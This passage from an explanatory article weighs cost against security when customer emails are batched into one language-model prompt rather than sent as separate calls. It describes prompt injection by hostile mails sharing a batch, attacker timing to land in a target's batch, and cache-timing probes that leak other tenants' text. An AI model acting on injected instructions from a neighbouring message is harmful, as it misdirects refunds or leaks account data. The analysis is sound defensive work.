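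Cache entries also expire. Anthropic keeps them for five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used them. If mails arrive six minutes apart, Anthropic charges for writing the instructions again on every call, and the ten calls cost 53,000 tokens, more than they would without caching. Anthropic keeps an entry for an hour at a write rate of 2. OpenAI keeps entries for at least 30 minutes by default, and for at least 12 hours at a write rate of 2.5.

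Ten simultaneous calls can also cost 53,000 tokens, because on Claude a cache entry becomes available only when the first response starts, so all ten may miss. To avoid this, the help desk can send one mail first and the other nine once the answer to it begins. It can also start with a request that fills the cache without producing an answer, which both Anthropic and OpenAI accept. This adds one read, raising the total from 11,600 to 12,000 tokens. A few more misses are likely on busy services. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, requests above about 15 a minute for the same prefix spread to more machines, and each new machine starts with a miss.

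Another easy mistake is to end the cached part in the wrong place. Anthropic stores an entry only at a marked point, and its automatic setting puts the mark at the end of the prompt. For single mails, the entry would then include the customer's text, so no later mail would match it. Each call would be billed for writing 4,300 tokens, 53,750 in all. Putting the mark directly after the shared instructions avoids these repeated writes and keeps the customer's text out of the cache, where somebody else might probe for it. In long conversations, caching the history saves a lot, so they need a separate cache scope for each customer.

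### A discount for waiting

The asynchronous interfaces described earlier keep each message in its own prompt and cost half as much as synchronous requests. Anthropic's *Batch processing* lists a 50% discount on input and output, on top of any saving from caching. Most jobs finish within an hour, though some take up to 24. Google also charges half price, as does OpenAI for results within 24 hours. For some models, OpenAI takes 30% off requests that can wait two hours and 40% off those that can wait eight.

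Cache hits are less certain here because the provider chooses when to process each request. If a share h of calls hit the cache, the average cost of the instructions per call is

(h·r + (1 − h)·w)P.

Anthropic reports cache hit rates of 30% to 98%. With r = 0.1 and answers of 200 tokens, sending the ten mails as separate calls through the slow interface would cost the equivalent of 24,600 tokens at the lowest hit rate and 8,960 at the highest. A single batched prompt, sent immediately and without caching, costs 17,000, so the separate calls are cheaper once the hit rate exceeds about 63%. The help desk could also send the batched prompt through the slow interface, for 8,500. Compared with that, separate calls cost only about 5% more at the highest hit rate.

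### The price of a cache for each tenant

Separate calls can still share a cache, and dividing that cache between tenants has its own price. If T tenants send N requests that all open with the same instructions, and no entry expires, the instructions cost

TwP + (N − T)rP.

For 50 tenants with 20 requests each, w = 1.25 and r = 0.1, a separate cache for each tenant costs 157.5P. One shared cache would cost 101.15P, and no caching would cost 1,000P. Separating the caches therefore adds 56.35P, or about $2.25 per thousand requests at GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million tokens.

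Expiry can greatly change this result. Over an eight-hour day, a shared cache receives a request about every 29 seconds and stays warm, but each tenant sends one only every 24 minutes on average. If requests arrive at random, about 81% of the gaps between a tenant's requests are longer than five minutes, Anthropic's default cache lifetime, and separate caches would cost about 1,045P, slightly more than no caching. With one-hour entries, the cost falls to about 343P, despite the higher price of writes.

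A separate cache for every customer would be even worse if each customer sent only one mail. A thousand customers would cause a thousand cache writes and cost 1,250P. The help desk should cache the instructions for each client firm and leave the text of single mails out of the cache.

Separating caches takes extra computing time on an operator's own server. Sun and Xiao (2026) found in *Isonomy* that a saturated server with a separate cache for each account kept 95% of the throughput of full sharing on one workload, and 80% on another in which accounts had more text in common. Separation can increase delays much more than it reduces throughput. Yan and Zhang had 64 tenants send the same prefix to a server near its capacity. The time to first token was 0.54 seconds with a shared cache and nearly 1.8 seconds with separate ones, because repeated computation delayed everyone in the queue.

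*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows why it is difficult to avoid this cost by sharing a cache and hiding the hits. When a hit saves work, every request queued behind it also finishes earlier. An attacker can place short requests around a guess at cached text and time those, even if the server delays the answer to the guess itself. The paper proves that the amount of leakage a provider allows limits how much a tenant can benefit from other people's cached text. With no leakage, only the provider keeps the savings. The paper recommends a separate salt for each trust domain.

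*Isonomy* presents a system that hides cache hits and keeps 98% of the throughput of full sharing, but only for services whose clients cannot detect one another's load. In tests on the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini services, a long prompt had no measurable effect on short requests sent at about the same time. The two papers are therefore compatible. A large commercial service may be able to hide its hits this way, but a help desk with one server probably cannot.

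### How many messages meet a hostile one

To decide whether separation is worth its price, an operator also needs to know how much harm it prevents. Suppose a share p of messages is hostile and the program forms batches of n at random. A harmless message has n − 1 companions, and the chance that at least one is hostile is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

If one message in a hundred is hostile, the chance that a given message shares its batch with at least one other message that is hostile is 8.6% for batches of ten and 38.9% for batches of 50. The chance is zero when each message is processed in a separate call.

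Meeting a hostile message does not always cause harm. Let s be the chance that a hostile message changes any particular answer next to it. If these chances are independent, the share of harmless messages with a changed answer is

A = 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ⁻¹.

In BatchSafeBench, s was at least 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet without a defence. With s = 62%, p = 1% and n = 10, A is 5.4%. If s were only 1%, A would be 0.09%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so an operator should measure s on its own system or try a range of values.

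If each changed answer causes an average loss of L, and a separate call costs c more than a share of a batch, separation saves money when

A × L > c.

On Opus 5.5 with a warm cache, c is $0.00072. With p = 1% and s = 62%, separation pays if the average loss is more than 1.3 cents. With one hostile message in 10,000 and s = 1%, the average loss must exceed $80. If separate calls also use 100 extra reasoning tokens per mail, these thresholds rise to about 5 cents and $300.

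The formulas apply when messages are batched at random, but an attacker may be able to choose which messages share a batch. Suppose the help desk receives 1,000 mails a day and one is hostile. In random batches of ten, a particular customer's mail has a 0.9% chance of sharing a batch with the hostile one. If the program instead groups mails as they arrive, a fraudster who knows when the customer will write can send the hostile mail at the same time. A fraudster could plausibly know this when the shop has just told its customers about a late delivery.

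Shuffling the day's mail would bring that customer's risk back to 0.9%, but the hostile mail would still share a batch with mail from nine people. A fraudster could also space hostile mails so that one lands in every batch. This would take about 111 hostile mails per 1,000 harmless ones and expose every customer, whereas the same number placed at random would expose about 61%.

An attacker with direct access to a server can time requests very precisely. *Where the Savings Go* describes a cache attack in which 51 requests sent within about 76 milliseconds had an estimated 80% chance of avoiding all other traffic, even though the server was running at half capacity. A customer who sends email has much less control over timing, but the example shows why average traffic is a poor guide to the risk of a targeted attack.

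### Spam, account data and refunds

The next table applies both calculations to three help desk tasks, with 4,000 tokens of instructions and a warm cache. It uses Haiku 5.5 and batches of 50 for the spam task, and Opus 5.5 and batches of 10 for the other tasks. The losses per changed answer are assumptions. "Rare" attacks have p = 0.01% and s = 1%, and "frequent" attacks have p = 1% and s = 62%. All totals are for 100,000 harmless messages.

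| Task | Loss per changed answer | Extra cost of separate calls | Expected loss in batches, rare attacks | Expected loss in batches, frequent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting public mail for spam | $0.10 | $4 | $0.49 | $2,600 |
| Replies with account data | $100 | $72 | $90 | $544,000 |
| Refunds | $300 | $72 | $270 | $1.6 million |

Spam sorting is the only task for which batching is cheaper, and only if attacks are rare. The prompt needs no account data, software can restrict each answer to "spam" or "not spam", and staff can retrieve misfiled mail. But batching saves less than $4 per 100,000 mails, which would hardly cover the cost of building it. Batching is more worthwhile if the operator's own server is near capacity, or if the model generates long reasoning for each mail.

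For replies with account data, separate calls and batching come out close when attacks are rare, and which is better depends on a guess about the loss. The average also leaves out leaks from other customers' records and answers that reach the wrong person. Separation adds relatively little to the cost of this task because the records make each message longer. If every email comes with 700 tokens of records, ten separate calls on Opus 5.5 use the equivalent of 12,000 input tokens, 18% more than the 10,200 a batch uses.

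Each refund should get its own call under either assumption. The shop can reduce its losses by refunding only to the original card and never more than the order's price. A fraudster then gains little from a stranger's refund, though the shop can still lose money. Human approval would catch some errors in a batch, but if a clerk earns $20 an hour, a 30-second check costs about 17 cents, more than 200 times the extra cost of a separate call.

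### Accepting a small risk

Shared processing is easiest to justify when the text is public or belongs to one owner, the possible answers are few, and staff can reverse mistakes. Strict separation then uses computing power but provides little protection, and on a busy server it can make the people it is meant to protect wait longer. An operator can monitor the risk of batching by rerunning a random sample of batched messages in separate calls. A sudden increase in answers that differ from the batched ones would be a reason to stop batching.

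An operator calculating whether batching is worthwhile rarely knows p, and s can rise as soon as somebody finds a better attack. Losses also cluster, because a fraudster who finds wording that works will use it in many batches on the same day. The average loss over a year can therefore look acceptable even if one day's losses would ruin the shop. The operator keeps the savings from batching, while customers may bear much of the loss, so a calculation based only on the operator's costs will favour batching too much.

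The principle of least privilege gives a reason for separation that does not depend on probabilities. Sun and Xiao apply it to argue that permission to send and pay for requests should not let someone learn anything about other requests, even within one account. Google Cloud similarly advises multi-tenant services to match cache boundaries to their users' permissions.

Tasks also tend to change after an operator has judged them harmless. The furniture shop might start by moving spam to a folder, then decide to delete it automatically or block the senders. A customer whose message was mislabeled would then lose their complaint or their access to the help desk, and the ten-cent loss in the table would no longer apply. If the help desk batches its spam sorting, no label should trigger an action that staff cannot undo.
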